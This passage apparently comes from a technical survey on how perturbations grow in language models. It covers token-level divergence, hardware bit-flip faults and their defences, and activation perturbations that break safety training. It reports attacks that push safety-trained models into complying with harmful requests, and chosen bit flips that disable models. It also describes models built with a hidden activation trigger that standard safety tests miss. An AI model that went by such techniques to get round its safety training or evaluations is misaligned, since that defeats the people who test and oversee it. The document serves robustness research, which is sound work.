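So far, growth has meant growth from one layer to the next while the model computes a single token. A perturbation can also grow from one token to the next, as the model adds each token it generates to its input and runs again.

Jaca and colleagues made two copies of a prompt's embeddings that differed by about 0.0004, then had the model write an answer to each. The model always chose the token with the highest logit, so its choices weren't random. In about 90% of pairs, the answers were identical at first, and the distance between their activations sometimes shrank. Then the model chose different tokens for the two answers, and the texts quickly diverged.

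A Lyapunov exponent describes steady growth, so it does not fit this pattern well. The researchers fitted exponential curves, but the match was generally poor. They instead counted the tokens before the first difference, which is easier to interpret but depends on how often the model comes close to a tie.

For example, suppose a small perturbation can change the model's choice of token only where the top two logits are almost equal, which happens at one token in 500. A 1,000-token answer has about an 86% chance of including at least one such token. The model would therefore look stable in a test of single tokens but unstable in a test of long answers.

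Attention carries the perturbation forward. When Jaca and colleagues let each token attend only to itself, the answers never diverged. With a very short attention window, they diverged almost immediately. With a medium window, they often stayed identical because the perturbed prompt left the window before any token changed. With a long window, they diverged, but later than with the very short one.

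A perturbation can grow across layers while fading across token positions. Ostrow and colleagues' model of transformer Jacobians uses a separate exponent for each, since a single exponent for the whole model would not show the difference. With an exponent of 0.1 per layer, a perturbation grows about 7.4 times over 20 layers. If it also has an exponent of −0.05 per token, its effect after those 20 layers is back to the original size 40 tokens later.

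Generation can also become more stable. GPT-2 and Pythia often fall into loops in which they repeat the same phrase. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* found that in GPT-2, the smallest gap between the repeated token and the next most likely token had a median of 0.36 in the second repetition and 3.63 in the twentieth. A perturbation that could break the loop early on might have no effect later.

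Divergence between two texts does not by itself show that an attack succeeded. A model can refuse a harmful request in many different words, so two answers may share almost no tokens and be equally safe.

### How the findings may fit together

The studies used perturbations of very different sizes. Perturbation lengths are not directly comparable across models and layers, but these differences are too large for that to matter much.

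| Study | Length of perturbation | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Islam and colleagues | around 10⁻¹⁰ | No change at all, or a jump caused by rounding |
| Jaca and colleagues | around 0.0004 | Proportional to the perturbation |
| Lee and Heimersheim | up to 101 | Slow at first, then faster |
| Janiak and colleagues | up to the distance between two activations | Flat, then a jump, then flat |

All four could be true of one model. Its output could follow a smooth curve that is shallow near normal activations and steep at the boundaries between regions, with tiny steps caused by rounding errors. On a small enough part of the curve, the response would look proportional. No study has tested the whole range in a single model, so this is an inference.

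A plateau also doesn't require a gain below 1. Suppose two activations are a distance of 1 apart and moving from one to the other changes the output by 100. The output changes by 8 over the first 40% of the path, by 84 over the next 20% and by 8 over the last 40%. The gain on each plateau is then 20, which is strong amplification as measured by the Jacobian. But the plateaus look almost flat on a graph of the whole path, because the gain at the boundary between them is 420. Janiak and colleagues plotted relative distances, so their plots can't show whether the gain on a plateau is 20 or 0.2.

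In this example, the gain at the starting point would poorly predict the length of a successful attack. If the decision changes once the output has moved by 50, dividing by the initial gain of 20 gives an estimated length of 2.5. The actual length is 0.5, because the gain rises sharply at the boundary. The estimate would overstate the model's robustness by a factor of five, and the error would grow as training sharpened the boundary. If language models behave this way, the distance to the nearest steep region should predict attacks better than the gain at a normal activation. But finding that distance requires a search over directions, much as finding an attack does.

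Differences in the direction of the perturbations probably explain some of the remaining disagreement. Spectral norms describe the most amplified direction, while plateau experiments mostly used random directions, differences between activations, or estimated features. It is unknown whether the few most amplified directions also lead to the nearest boundary. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim included directions found by searching for a large effect, but they measured how far activations moved, not whether the model's decision changed.

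The margin probably matters most when the perturbation is tiny. Jumps with an apparent gain in the millions did not change Llama's decision when it was far from a tie, but even a perturbation in the least amplified direction could change it near a tie, so the margin alone would have distinguished these cases. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* also leaves open whether the alignment between layers predicts robustness.

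Existing methods can test these explanations. Using one model and one set of prompts, researchers could increase the perturbation from the scale of rounding errors to the distance between two activations and record the margin at every step. They would need to repeat this along the most amplified directions, estimated features and random directions, then attack the same prompts and check which measurements had predicted the results of the attacks.

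## Hardware faults and corrupted weights in language models

Rounding errors are the smallest perturbations inside a running model. A flipped bit can cause a change nearly as small or one larger than any activation the model normally produces, depending on which bit it is. Radiation, ageing chips and low voltage cause accidental bit flips, which engineers call soft errors. An attacker who can write to a model's memory can also flip bits deliberately.

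If measured sensitivity predicts which faults matter, an operator could protect a small part of the model instead of all of it. The evidence so far is mixed, because the size of the fault often matters more than the network's response to it.

### Random faults

Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, flipped bits in three open models with about 4 to 9 billion parameters while the models worked on 13 tasks covering reasoning, multilingual questions, mathematics and programming. Each trial flipped one bit at a random place, either in an activation just after the model computed it (a computation fault) or in a weight (a memory fault). The models always chose the token with the highest logit, so any change in an answer came from the fault.

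The researchers also varied the timing. In the first stage, called prefill, a model processes the whole prompt and stores intermediate results for each token in a key–value cache. It then generates the first token of its answer, followed by the rest. The table gives average accuracy over the three models on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and HumanEval, a set of programming problems.

| Time of fault | BoolQ, computation | BoolQ, memory | HumanEval, computation | HumanEval, memory |
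|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 83.71 | 83.71 | 42.43 | 42.43 |
| Prefill | 82.81 | 82.05 | 40.18 | 38.23 |
| First token | 79.47 | 83.12 | 38.48 | 37.43 |
| Later tokens | 83.71 | 83.71 | 41.99 | 41.85 |

A random bit flip lowered the score by only 4 or 5 points, even when it happened at the worst moment. On BoolQ, the first token determines the answer, so later faults don't change it. On HumanEval, memory faults did more harm than computation faults, because a corrupted weight affects every later token.

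A fault's effect also depends on the token the model is generating. For one mathematics problem, Huang and colleagues injected 100 faults at every fourth step between steps 4 and 64. The answer almost always stayed correct at most of these steps, but accuracy fell by up to 10% at two others. They suggest that those two steps produce tokens the reasoning depends on, such as numbers used in a calculation. A narrow margin between the top two tokens could also explain the drops.

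### Why one exponent bit does most of the damage

The models in these tests stored numbers in float16, a 16-bit format. Bit 15 holds the sign, bits 10 to 14 hold an exponent E between 0 and 31, and the other ten bits hold a fraction. For ordinary values the stored number is ±2^(E − 15) × (1 + fraction).

When Huang and colleagues flipped bit 14, the top exponent bit, during prefill, Phi's accuracy on BoolQ was 62.79. Flipping any other bit left it between 80.46 and 92.89. Phi scored only 84.00 without any fault, so these figures are either noisy or come from a different sample of questions. Even so, flipping bit 14 lowered accuracy by about 21 points from the fault-free score. Averaged over 16 equally likely bits, that is a loss of 1.3 points, which equals the entire loss that random computation faults caused in Phi during prefill.

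The top exponent bit is different because flipping it can turn a small number into a very large one. Suppose an activation entry is 0.5, which float16 stores with exponent E = 14, or 01110 in binary. Flipping the top bit gives 11110, or 30, and the number becomes 2¹⁵ = 32,768. If this is one of 3,072 entries in the residual stream and the others have a typical size of 1, the original vector has a length of about 55, so the perturbation is roughly 590 times as long as the original activation vector.

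The next normalisation step divides every entry by the vector's root-mean-square size, which is now about 591. The corrupted entry becomes about 55 and the others about 0.002, so the next part of the block receives almost nothing except the fault. Doubling the fault would barely change this result, whereas the Jacobian at the original activation would predict twice the effect. The Jacobian is therefore little use for predicting the effect of a change this large.

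Other flips are much milder. Any number below 2 in magnitude has a zero in bit 14, and flipping any other bit leaves it below 2. A flip of bit 13 can multiply 0.005 by 256, but the result is only 1.28. Flipping bit 14 turns a number between 1 and 2 into infinity or an invalid value, and shrinks a number of 2 or more almost to zero.

This arithmetic also explains the researchers' ranking of number formats from most to least able to recover: quantised integers, float16, float32 and bfloat16. Quantised integers store each weight as a whole number of small steps. The table shows what happens to 0.5 when its most damaging bit flips, assuming for the integers that the largest storable value is about 1.

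| Format | What 0.5 becomes | Chance that a random flip hits this bit |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit integer | about −0.5 | 1 in 8 |
| float16 | 32,768 | 1 in 16 |
| float32 | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ | 1 in 32 |
| bfloat16 | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ | 1 in 16 |

Huang and colleagues attribute bfloat16's weakness to its long exponent. Float32's exponent is the same length, but float32 has twice as many bits in total, so a random flip is half as likely to hit the dangerous bit.

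Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, observed such a jump in a real calculation. They flipped bits in the registers of a graphics processor while it ran six small language models. One flip changed a float32 value from about 0.2 to about 6.8 × 10³⁷, and the model's output was wrong. Flips of the top exponent bit silently changed the output in 23.4% of runs for GPT-2 and 24.2% for Llama 3.2. The rate for low-order bits was below 1%. Flipping the sign bit did far less harm than flipping the top exponent bit.

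Many of the failures did not involve amplification in the network. Processors also use registers to hold memory addresses, and a corrupted address usually crashes the program. Faults in low-order bits crashed about 17% of runs, although they rarely changed the text. Even among 200 silent errors that Chai and colleagues traced, 11% came from reading or writing the wrong address, which the model's Jacobian would not predict.

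With one fault per run, 21.7% of runs crashed or gave a changed output, and with eight faults 85.6% did. If the faults acted independently, we would expect 1 − 0.783⁸, or 85.9%, so they show little sign of reinforcing or cancelling each other.

### Which layers and components are fragile

These experiments do not give a sensitivity measure a stable ranking of layers to predict, because the most vulnerable layers were early in one study and late in the other. Chai and colleagues found an error rate of nearly 0.3 for layer 0 of Llama-3.2-3B and much lower rates in its middle and later layers. Most layers of the two Qwen3 models had error rates below 0.05. Huang and colleagues found that faults in later layers did more harm. On science questions, Phi scored between 81.26 and 82.21 with a fault in any of its first 29 blocks, and between 80.16 and 80.39 with a fault in one of the last three.

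The conflict may come from when the faults were injected. Huang and colleagues injected them only while the model processed the last token of the prompt. A fault in an early layer could then fade over many layers, while one in a late layer went almost straight to the logits. Chai and colleagues sampled faults from the whole run, including prefill. During prefill, a fault in an early layer at any token can spread to later tokens through attention, but a fault in the last block's output at an earlier token can't affect the next-token prediction. The layer ranking would then depend on when faults occur as well as on the network.

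Some of the peaks may also be due to chance. Chai and colleagues ran 5,000 injections per model, an average of fewer than 180 per layer in a 28-layer model. Huang and colleagues saw similar irregularity when they corrupted the key–value cache directly. In Phi, accuracy was 82.50 for faults in layer 8 and 73.33 for faults in layer 9.

Results for components are more consistent. Huang and colleagues found that the most fragile component of the last block was the projection at the end of the feed-forward part, where faults lowered Phi's accuracy on BoolQ from 84.00 to 76.78. The projection at the start was the most robust. They attribute the difference to dimension, because the first projection spreads the signal over a longer vector and the last compresses it again.

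Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *ReaLM*, explain the same weak point differently. They injected errors into OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-2-7B and found two fragile components, the output projection of attention and the final feed-forward projection. Normalisation follows both, so one large error can distort every entry of the vector, as in the worked example. Errors elsewhere stay more local. For instance, the softmax inside attention keeps its outputs between 0 and 1, however large the preceding error is.

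The normalisation explanation fits more of the evidence, since attention's output projection is fragile in many models even though it doesn't compress anything. It is also compatible with Chai and colleagues' finding that faults inside the normalisation layers did little harm. A large error does damage when it enters the normalisation, because it changes the number that everything else is divided by.

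Differences in size can distort comparisons of how sensitive a model's components are to bit flips. Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, flipped each bit of a component's weights with the same small probability. Attention and feed-forward weights were the most sensitive and token embeddings the least. But feed-forward weights make up over 60% of the parameters in the models they tested, so they also received the most flips. The embedding table has a row for every token in the vocabulary, and a model reads only the rows for tokens in its text, so most flips in the table would not affect the calculation.

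Wen and colleagues also recorded how the answers failed. On mathematics problems, low error rates mostly produced fluent text with faulty reasoning. Higher rates produced answers that mixed languages or stopped early, and the highest produced strings of meaningless tokens. Faulty reasoning is harder for a user to notice than meaningless tokens because it looks like an ordinary mistake.

### A measure of sensitivity for single weights

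A layer contains millions of weights, and a hardware fault usually corrupts one of them. *Breach in the Shield* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score, first-order local influence (FI), that can be computed for individual weights, pixels or embedding entries.

Let f be minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to its chosen answer. For a small perturbation, FI compares the squared change in f with the squared distance between the old and new output distributions, and takes the largest ratio over all directions of change. If g is the gradient of f with respect to the perturbed numbers, the result is

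FI = gᵀG⁻¹g,

where G is the Fisher information matrix for those numbers. Zhang and colleagues' metric for image classifiers used the norm of such a matrix as the score. FI divides by the matrix instead.

FI does not change under the rescaling of neighbouring layers that Jiang and colleagues described, because the division cancels the resulting factors in g and G. A Jacobian norm for one layer's weights becomes ten times smaller when those weights are multiplied by ten and the next layer's are divided by ten, although the network is no more stable.

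This invariance has a price. For a single weight, let s_y be the derivative of the log-probability of answer y, and let s be its value for the chosen answer. The formula becomes

FI = s² / Σ p_y s_y²,

where p_y is the probability of answer y. If all the derivatives are a million times smaller, FI stays the same. It measures how a weight's influence is divided among the answers and ignores how strong that influence is. With only two possible answers, FI equals (1 − p)/p for every weight that has any effect, where p is the probability of the chosen answer, so it can't rank weights at all on a single question.

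With more possible answers, the score is at most (1 − p)/p. The 2025 version of *Breach in the Shield* describes an image question that the model answered with a probability of 0.72, which gives a limit of 0.39, but it reports scores of up to 4.9. The researchers may have summed scores over parts of the image or calculated them differently. This discrepancy makes it harder to explain why the measure works.

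FI works in the experiments. Dai and colleagues compared it with the Jacobian norm by masking the ten highest-scoring pixels of an image or perturbing the highest-scoring 0.1% of embedding dimensions. Lower accuracy means the score found more fragile inputs. The image rows are for questions about actions, and the text rows are averages over four subjects.

| Model and perturbation | None | Random choice | Jacobian norm | FI |
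|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL, pixels | 81.4% | 81.2% | 66.8% | 32.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, pixels | 89.0% | 89.1% | 77.8% | 76.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, embeddings | 76.7% | 76.0% | 62.3% | 60.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, embeddings | 82.3% | 81.8% | 74.6% | 73.7% |

Both scores are far better than a random choice. FI outperforms the Jacobian norm by a wide margin in the oldest model, but by only 1 or 2 points in the newer ones.

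The results for weights are more striking. Dai and colleagues set weights to zero in a Qwen model and tested it on four-option geography questions. Zeroing the 1% of weights with the highest FI reduced accuracy to below the 25% expected from guessing, while zeroing a random 5% had little effect. According to the 2025 version, they drew the random weights only from those with lower FI, which slightly exaggerates the contrast.

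The gap was smaller in some other models. When the researchers zeroed 6% of the weights in Llama-2-13B, its answers scored 0.52 for word overlap with the originals if the weights were chosen by FI and 0.59 if they were chosen at random. At 10%, the scores were 0.18 and 0.68.

Dai and colleagues did not compare FI with the Jacobian norm in the weight experiments, so there is no evidence that invariance helped there. A simpler alternative is the weight multiplied by its derivative, an established pruning score called SNIP. This product is also unchanged by the rescaling above, and it is the first-order estimate of the effect of setting the weight to zero. They tested it on embeddings, where it did no better than the Jacobian norm, but not on the zeroing of weights, for which it is better suited.

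The first-order effect of a fault is the derivative times the size of the change. Zeroing a weight w changes it by |w|, flipping its sign changes it by 2|w|, and flipping its top exponent bit can multiply it by 65,536 in float16. A score that omits the size of the change can therefore rank weights for at most one kind of fault. The number of weights affected also matters, since damaging 1% of a 7-billion-parameter model changes 70 million weights, which is very different from flipping one bit.

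### A few chosen flips

Chosen bit flips can severely damage a model without making any weight very large. In *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2026) reduced the accuracy of the reasoning model Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking from 78% to 0% by flipping the signs of two weights. A sign flip leaves a weight's magnitude unchanged, so the collapse must come from how the network uses those two weights. The attacker needs write access to the stored model but no data.

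Random sign flips are mostly harmless compared with chosen ones. In many of the 48 image classifiers that Galil and colleagues tested, even 100,000 random flips did not consistently lower accuracy. The same gap between random and chosen perturbations appears when people add noise to images.

Random fault tests can also miss weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. The Qwen3 model is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many feed-forward experts. Huang and colleagues found a model of this type notably robust to random memory faults, because most bit flips land in experts that the current task doesn't use. Two flips in two well-chosen experts still disabled the Qwen3 model. Galil and colleagues did not test whether a gain measurement would have identified the same weights.

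Liu and Chen (2026), in *Rotated Robustness*, provide the most direct evidence that local gain matters. They studied models with weights stored as 8-bit integers. In a linear layer, changing the weight w_jk by Δ changes the output y_k by x_jΔ, where x_j is the input activation that the weight multiplies. The gain is x_j, so they scored each input channel j by the largest magnitude its activation reached on ordinary text.

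They then looked at three single-bit faults, each of which ruined a different model. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text. A value of 5 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens.

| Model | Perplexity before | Perplexity after one flip | Sensitivity rank of the channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 25.17 | 2,480 | 2nd of 768 |
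| Llama-2-7B | 5.18 | 21,800 | 1st of 4,096 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.13 | 428,000 | 1st of 3,584 |

Three matches this close are very unlikely to be chance. They show that faults on the most sensitive channels can be ruinous, but not that most such faults are.

Another of Liu and Chen's experiments suggests that few bits can ruin a model alone. They flipped each bit of the linear-layer weights in Qwen2.5-7B with probability 0.0003, or about 15.7 million flips per trial. Perplexity rose above 100 in only 3.4% of 1,000 trials. If single bits caused those failures, only about 115 of the model's 52 billion eligible bits can ruin it alone. The most sensitive channel in the table feeds more than 10,000 weights, so most flips there must be fairly harmless. The channel's gain greatly narrows the search for fatal bits but doesn't identify them.

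The same experiment shows how much the number format matters. In Wen and colleagues' tests, the corrupted answers had mostly become meaningless tokens once the error rate reached 10⁻⁸, or about 1,100 bit flips in a 7-billion-parameter model with 16-bit weights. A model with integer weights usually withstood more than 10,000 times as many flips, although the tasks and models differ.

### Defences and their costs

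Liu and Chen's defence, Rotated Robustness, spreads large activations over many channels. It multiplies a layer's input X by an orthogonal matrix Q and the layer's weights W by the transpose of Q. The output stays the same apart from rounding, because (XQ)(QᵀW) = XW. In two dimensions, for example, Q can turn an input of (a, 0) into (a/√2, a/√2). Repeating this mixing spreads one large value over thousands of entries.

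In Qwen2.5-7B, the sensitive channel reached a magnitude of 141. Spread over 2,048 entries, it contributes 141/√2,048, or about 3.1, to each, so a faulty stored weight multiplies a much smaller number.

The rotation shrinks only the largest individual entries of the gradient with respect to the layer's weights, and does not reduce the network's overall sensitivity. Apart from rounding, the model computes the same function of its input, so its Jacobian is the same. The gradient also keeps its Frobenius norm, and FI for all those weights taken together would not change either. Hardware faults corrupt individual stored numbers, so a norm for the whole model, or a measure that ignores how the model stores its weights, would not show the improvement.

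Liu and Chen attacked eight models with a gradient-guided search, which they repeated for each defence. Without protection, every model's perplexity rose above 100 after between 2 and 18 bit flips. With the rotation, six of the models stayed below 100 after 100 flips, and the other two crossed that threshold at the 79th and 99th flips. The protected Llama-2-7B had a perplexity of 5.31 after 100 flips, compared with 5.18 for the undamaged original.

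A control experiment tested whether the sensitivity score was responsible by keeping the same amount of mixing but assigning channels to it at random. The version guided by sensitivity did better in all 12 comparisons. For Llama-2-7B, the perplexity after 100 flips was 5.31 when the score guided the assignment and about 181,000 when the assignment was random. This is stronger evidence for the score than the three matching faults, because only the assignment of channels changed.

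The sensitivity score matters less if the defender can accept a larger slowdown and rotate everything. A generic rotation designed for compressing models gave similar protection on five of the eight models, but it added 14% to 68% to the time needed to process a prompt. Rotated Robustness, which uses the score to target its rotations, added 5% to 14%. It also added 0.5% to 9.8% to the time per generated token and at most 0.6% to storage.

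With either rotation, none of the four models failed in 1,000 trials of random bit flips. This clearly shows a benefit only for Qwen2.5-7B, since the other three failed in no more than 0.2% of trials without protection. An attacker who knew the rotation could reproduce the original one-bit faults, but this took between 1,906 and 12,197 bit changes. A better attack might need fewer. The defence covers only the weights of linear layers, so faults in normalisation parameters and other stored values remain a risk.

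ReaLM decides which errors to correct based on how sensitive the model is to them, without changing that sensitivity. It detects errors with checksums. Multiplying the column sums of A by B should give the column sums of the matrix product AB, so a mismatch reveals an error in the calculation. A conventional system repeats the calculation after every mismatch, while ReaLM repeats it only if there are enough large errors to harm the output.

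Xie and colleagues set these thresholds by injecting errors into each component. Robust components tolerated a few large errors or many small ones, but not a moderate number of medium-sized ones, whereas fragile components failed after a few large errors. This difference can't be described with a single gain figure, which assumes that harm grows steadily with the size of the error.

The checking circuit added 1.42% to the chip's area and 1.79% to its power use. It lets the chip run at a lower voltage, which saves energy but causes more errors. For one attention component of OPT-1.3B, ReaLM cut the rise in perplexity from 18.54 to 0.29. Energy savings over earlier methods reached 35.83% in robust components but were only about 2% to 3% in fragile ones, where most large errors still need correction. ReaLM assumes the stored weights are correct, so it does not protect against an attacker who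 has changed them.

Huang and colleagues tested several measures that need less computation. Checksums on only the fragile projections recovered between 80% and 90% of the lost accuracy while covering about 31% of the matrix calculations. Generating the first token twice and comparing the results caught 82.2% of harmful computation faults and made the first token 3.37% slower. That check would miss a corrupted weight, which would normally produce the same wrong token both times.

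They also switched Phi's most fragile projection from float16 to 8-bit integers. On BoolQ, this raised accuracy under first-token faults from 79.35 to 81.74 but lowered fault-free accuracy from 84.00 to 82.93. By these figures, the switch improves average accuracy only if a fault affects more than about 31% of answers. Real hardware faults are far rarer than that, so for most users the switch would lower average accuracy.

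## Perturbing the activations of safety-trained models

An activation-level attack pushes a whole activation in a chosen direction, unlike a hardware fault, which corrupts whichever number it hits. The obvious test for a model trained to refuse harmful requests is whether such a push makes it comply.

In *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran this test on 12 open models and concluded that small shifts in activations can undo safety training. Their success rates were high, but their perturbations were as large in norm as the activations.

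### Twelve models, one layer at a time

The researchers perturbed one layer at a time while each model answered 100 harmful requests from AdvBench. The 12 models have 432 layers in total, which gives 43,200 answers from perturbed models. Six of the models form three pairs, each with a base version, trained only to predict text, and an instruct version, also trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Another language model judged whether each answer was unsafe, and it agreed with human labels on 79 of 100 sampled answers.

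In the main experiment, Gu and colleagues perturbed the activations in a random direction, applying the perturbation again before each new token. They report the share of requests for which the attack worked on at least one layer (the any-layer rate) and the success rate at the layer where it worked most often (the worst-layer rate). They also used gradients to choose directions intended to make a compliant reply more likely.

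| Model | Any layer, random | Any layer, gradient | Worst layer, random | Worst layer, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, base | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, instruct | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruct | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.82 |

Without a perturbation, the instruct models almost always refused. Under attack, their any-layer rates came close to those of the base models.

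The any-layer rate is high partly because the attacker gets one attempt per layer. If each layer had an independent 5% chance of success, a 28-layer model would have an any-layer rate of 76% and an 80-layer model 98%. The judge's mistakes add up in the same way. If it wrongly called 5% of safe answers unsafe, a 32-layer model that never complied could still score 81%. In practice, successes at different layers often involved the same requests, so the inflation is smaller. Depth alone doesn't explain the differences between models, since Llama-2-13B-Chat has 40 layers and the lowest rates of the eight models in the main comparison.

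A rate per attempt avoids this problem. Gu and colleagues built a benchmark using only attacks that a second check confirmed had turned a safe answer into an unsafe one. They made 29,600 attempts on eight models with 296 layers in total, and 4,862 attacks, about 16%, passed the check. This slightly understates the success rate, because the check excluded requests that a model had already answered unsafely.

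Gu and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.8 between the any-layer and worst-layer rates. We should expect some correlation, because both rates are outcomes of the same attack and the first can never be lower than the second. The correlation is not evidence about whether a measurement made before the attack would have predicted either rate.

### Random and chosen directions

The gradient-chosen perturbations had the same length as the random ones, so any difference in success comes from their direction. For the instruct version of Llama-3.1-8B, the any-layer rate rose only from 0.96 to 0.99 because it was already close to 1. The worst-layer rate doubled from 0.41 to 0.82.

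Some of that doubling is due to chance, because the main experiment used a single random seed. Repeating it on this model with three seeds gave worst-layer rates of 0.42, 0.56 and 0.65 for the random direction. Compared with their average of 0.54, the gradient's advantage is 0.28 instead of 0.41. For the base version of the same model, the gradient did slightly worse than the random direction.

These success rates differ by a factor of two at most, much less than a Jacobian would suggest. Activations in Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096 entries, so if the model responded in proportion to the perturbation, a random vector would typically push it towards compliance about 64 times less than a gradient-chosen one of the same length. The perturbations were probably far too long for the gradient to describe the response. Because they were compared at only one length, the results also don't show how much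 shorter the gradient-chosen ones could have been and still worked.

Gu and colleagues came closer to measuring gain in a smaller experiment. They varied the perturbation's length from zero to its full value and found that the loss changed much more sharply along the gradient-chosen direction than along a random one. But they used only 20 samples and the base version of Llama-3.2-3B, which has no safety training to undo.

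### The likelihood of the original answer

To measure sensitivity, Gu and colleagues used the likelihood of the model's original answer. If the original answer y to a prompt x has tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, their probe is

−Σ log p(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1}),

where the sum runs over all the tokens. It rises when a perturbation makes the original answer less likely. Random perturbations raised it, and gradient-chosen ones raised it more in all four models they compared.

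The second result was almost guaranteed, because the probe measures nearly the same thing that the attack is designed to change. The gradient-chosen perturbations are meant to make a compliant reply more likely, which leaves less probability for the original refusal.

The probe can also rise when the model stays safe. Suppose a refusal originally begins with "Sorry" with probability 0.9, and a perturbation lowers this to 0.01 because the model is now more likely to begin with "Unfortunately". Even though the model still refuses, that one token raises the probe by 4.5.

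Gu and colleagues did not report whether the probe was higher for the requests and layers where attacks succeeded. To test it as a predictor, one could measure its rise under short perturbations, then check whether requests with a larger rise are easier to break with longer perturbations. The gap between the logits for a refusing and a complying first word would be a baseline that takes little compute.

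### How small the shifts were

Before adding a perturbation, Gu and colleagues rescaled its entries to have the same mean μ and standard deviation σ as the entries of the activation h. The squared length of a vector with d entries is d(μ² + σ²), so the perturbation has the same length as h.

If the mean is close to zero, a random perturbation is also nearly at right angles to h. The sum is then about 1.41 times as long as h and points 45 degrees away from it. After the next block normalises this sum, the original activation keeps only 71% of its strength, and the noise is just as strong. This shift is large and may well carry the activation off its plateau.

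The perturbation is also applied again at every token. Gu and colleagues found that as answers got longer, success rates rose and the perturbed model's predictions diverged further from the original model's. They interpret this as the perturbations accumulating. But once the two answers contain different words, the predictions are based on different texts, so they would diverge even if the perturbation did not grow inside the network.

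Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, independently tested random directions, with perturbations between 0.75 and 2 times the average length of an activation. They added each of 1,000 random vectors to the activations of two models and tested it on 100 harmful requests. On average, Llama3-8B complied with 17% of requests when the perturbations were twice the average activation length, and Qwen2.5-7B complied with 10% when they were 1.5 times that length. These averages are similar to the 16% per-attempt rate in Gu and colleagues' benchmark and much lower than its any-layer rates.

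In a test with a single request, Falcon3-7B complied most often, 4% of the time, when the perturbation was the same length as an average activation. Longer perturbations tended to make the text incoherent, which the judge counted as safe. A model can therefore score well on this kind of test by producing nonsense.

The size of the effect is also somewhat uncertain. The 2025 paper put compliance under random perturbations at 2% to 27%, while the abstract of the 2026 version of *The Rogue Scalpel* gives 1% to 13%.

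Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026), in *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, perturbed activations at one middle layer by only 6% of their length. They searched for the most harmful direction for each of 100 requests and compared the result with random perturbations of the same length. The attack succeeded on 3% of requests for Gemma 2 2B, 9% for Llama 3.2 3B and 48% for Qwen 2.5 3B, compared with 1%, 5% and 12% for random perturbations.

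They also tested four larger safety-trained models on 60 requests each. The perturbation found by search succeeded on 2% of requests for both Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, and on none for a version of Llama-3-8B hardened against such attacks. Qwen2.5-7B complied with 23% of requests when perturbed, but it already complied with 15% without a perturbation.

A better search might have found more successes, so these figures are lower limits on how vulnerable the models are. A tiny shift in a well-chosen direction can undo safety training in Qwen 2.5 3B, but the figures don't support a general claim that tiny shifts do so.

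### Fragile layers

Gu and colleagues say that successful attacks concentrate in a few "fragile layers". For six models, they compared the most fragile layer with the nearest layers on either side, using requests from their benchmark. The table counts layers from zero.

| Model | Worst layer | Success before it | Success at it | Success after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, base | 17 of 28 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
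| Llama-3.2-3B, instruct | 9 of 28 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, base | 27 of 28 | 0.40 | 0.44 | none |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, instruct | 14 of 28 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 23 of 32 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruct | 17 of 32 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

In every model except the instruct version of Qwen, the worst layer was hardly worse than its neighbours, so "fragile regions" is a better description than "fragile layers". In all three pairs, the instruct version's worst layer came earlier than the base version's. The researchers used these results to decide where to apply a defence that trains the model on perturbed activations.

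Korznikov and colleagues also found the middle layers of Llama3-8B most vulnerable. Vulnerability peaked at layer 15 and dropped sharply in later layers. The number of layers remaining after the perturbation can't fully explain this, because the earliest layers would then be the most vulnerable, and in these experiments they usually were not. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that refusal takes shape in the middle layers. Neither team measured the gain of each layer, so we don't know whether gain would have predicted which layers were most vulnerable.

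Training can also create a fragile layer that tests with random pushes miss. Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues trained versions of their three small models to refuse harmful requests as usual but comply after a particular small push at one middle layer. In the Gemma version, a 6% push along the trained direction at layer 13 raised compliance from 0% to 96%. The same push had no such effect at any other layer they tested, and a random push had no effect at any layer, even at four times the size.

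Ordinary safety tests did not reliably distinguish the altered models from the originals, and neither did a classifier that read their activations without changing them. An attack that searched for its own direction did distinguish them, succeeding on 54% to 86% of requests. Adversarial suffixes added to the input also worked more often on the altered Llama, succeeding on 52% of 25 requests, compared with 16% for the original. In this pair of models, sensitivity to activation changes went together with exploitability by an ordinary user, although the researchers had deliberately built in the sensitivity.

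### Harm per unit of perturbation

Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues also propose a score that resembles gain, but measures a loss of safety instead of a change in the activation. They call it the Latent Vulnerability Score. For one request, it is

(drop in harmlessness) / (log(1 + ‖δ‖) + 0.0001),

where ‖δ‖ is the length of the perturbation and a separate model rates how harmless each answer is. If the answer becomes more harmless, the drop counts as zero. The score for a model is the median over requests. The logarithm means that it isn't strictly harm per unit of length, since raising ‖δ‖ from 10 to 100 only about doubles the denominator.

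The table compares the score with the success rate of the separate attack at 6% of the activation's length. Both use the same middle layer.

| Model | Original: score | Original: attack success | Altered: score | Altered: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.22 | 3% | 0.56 | 54% |
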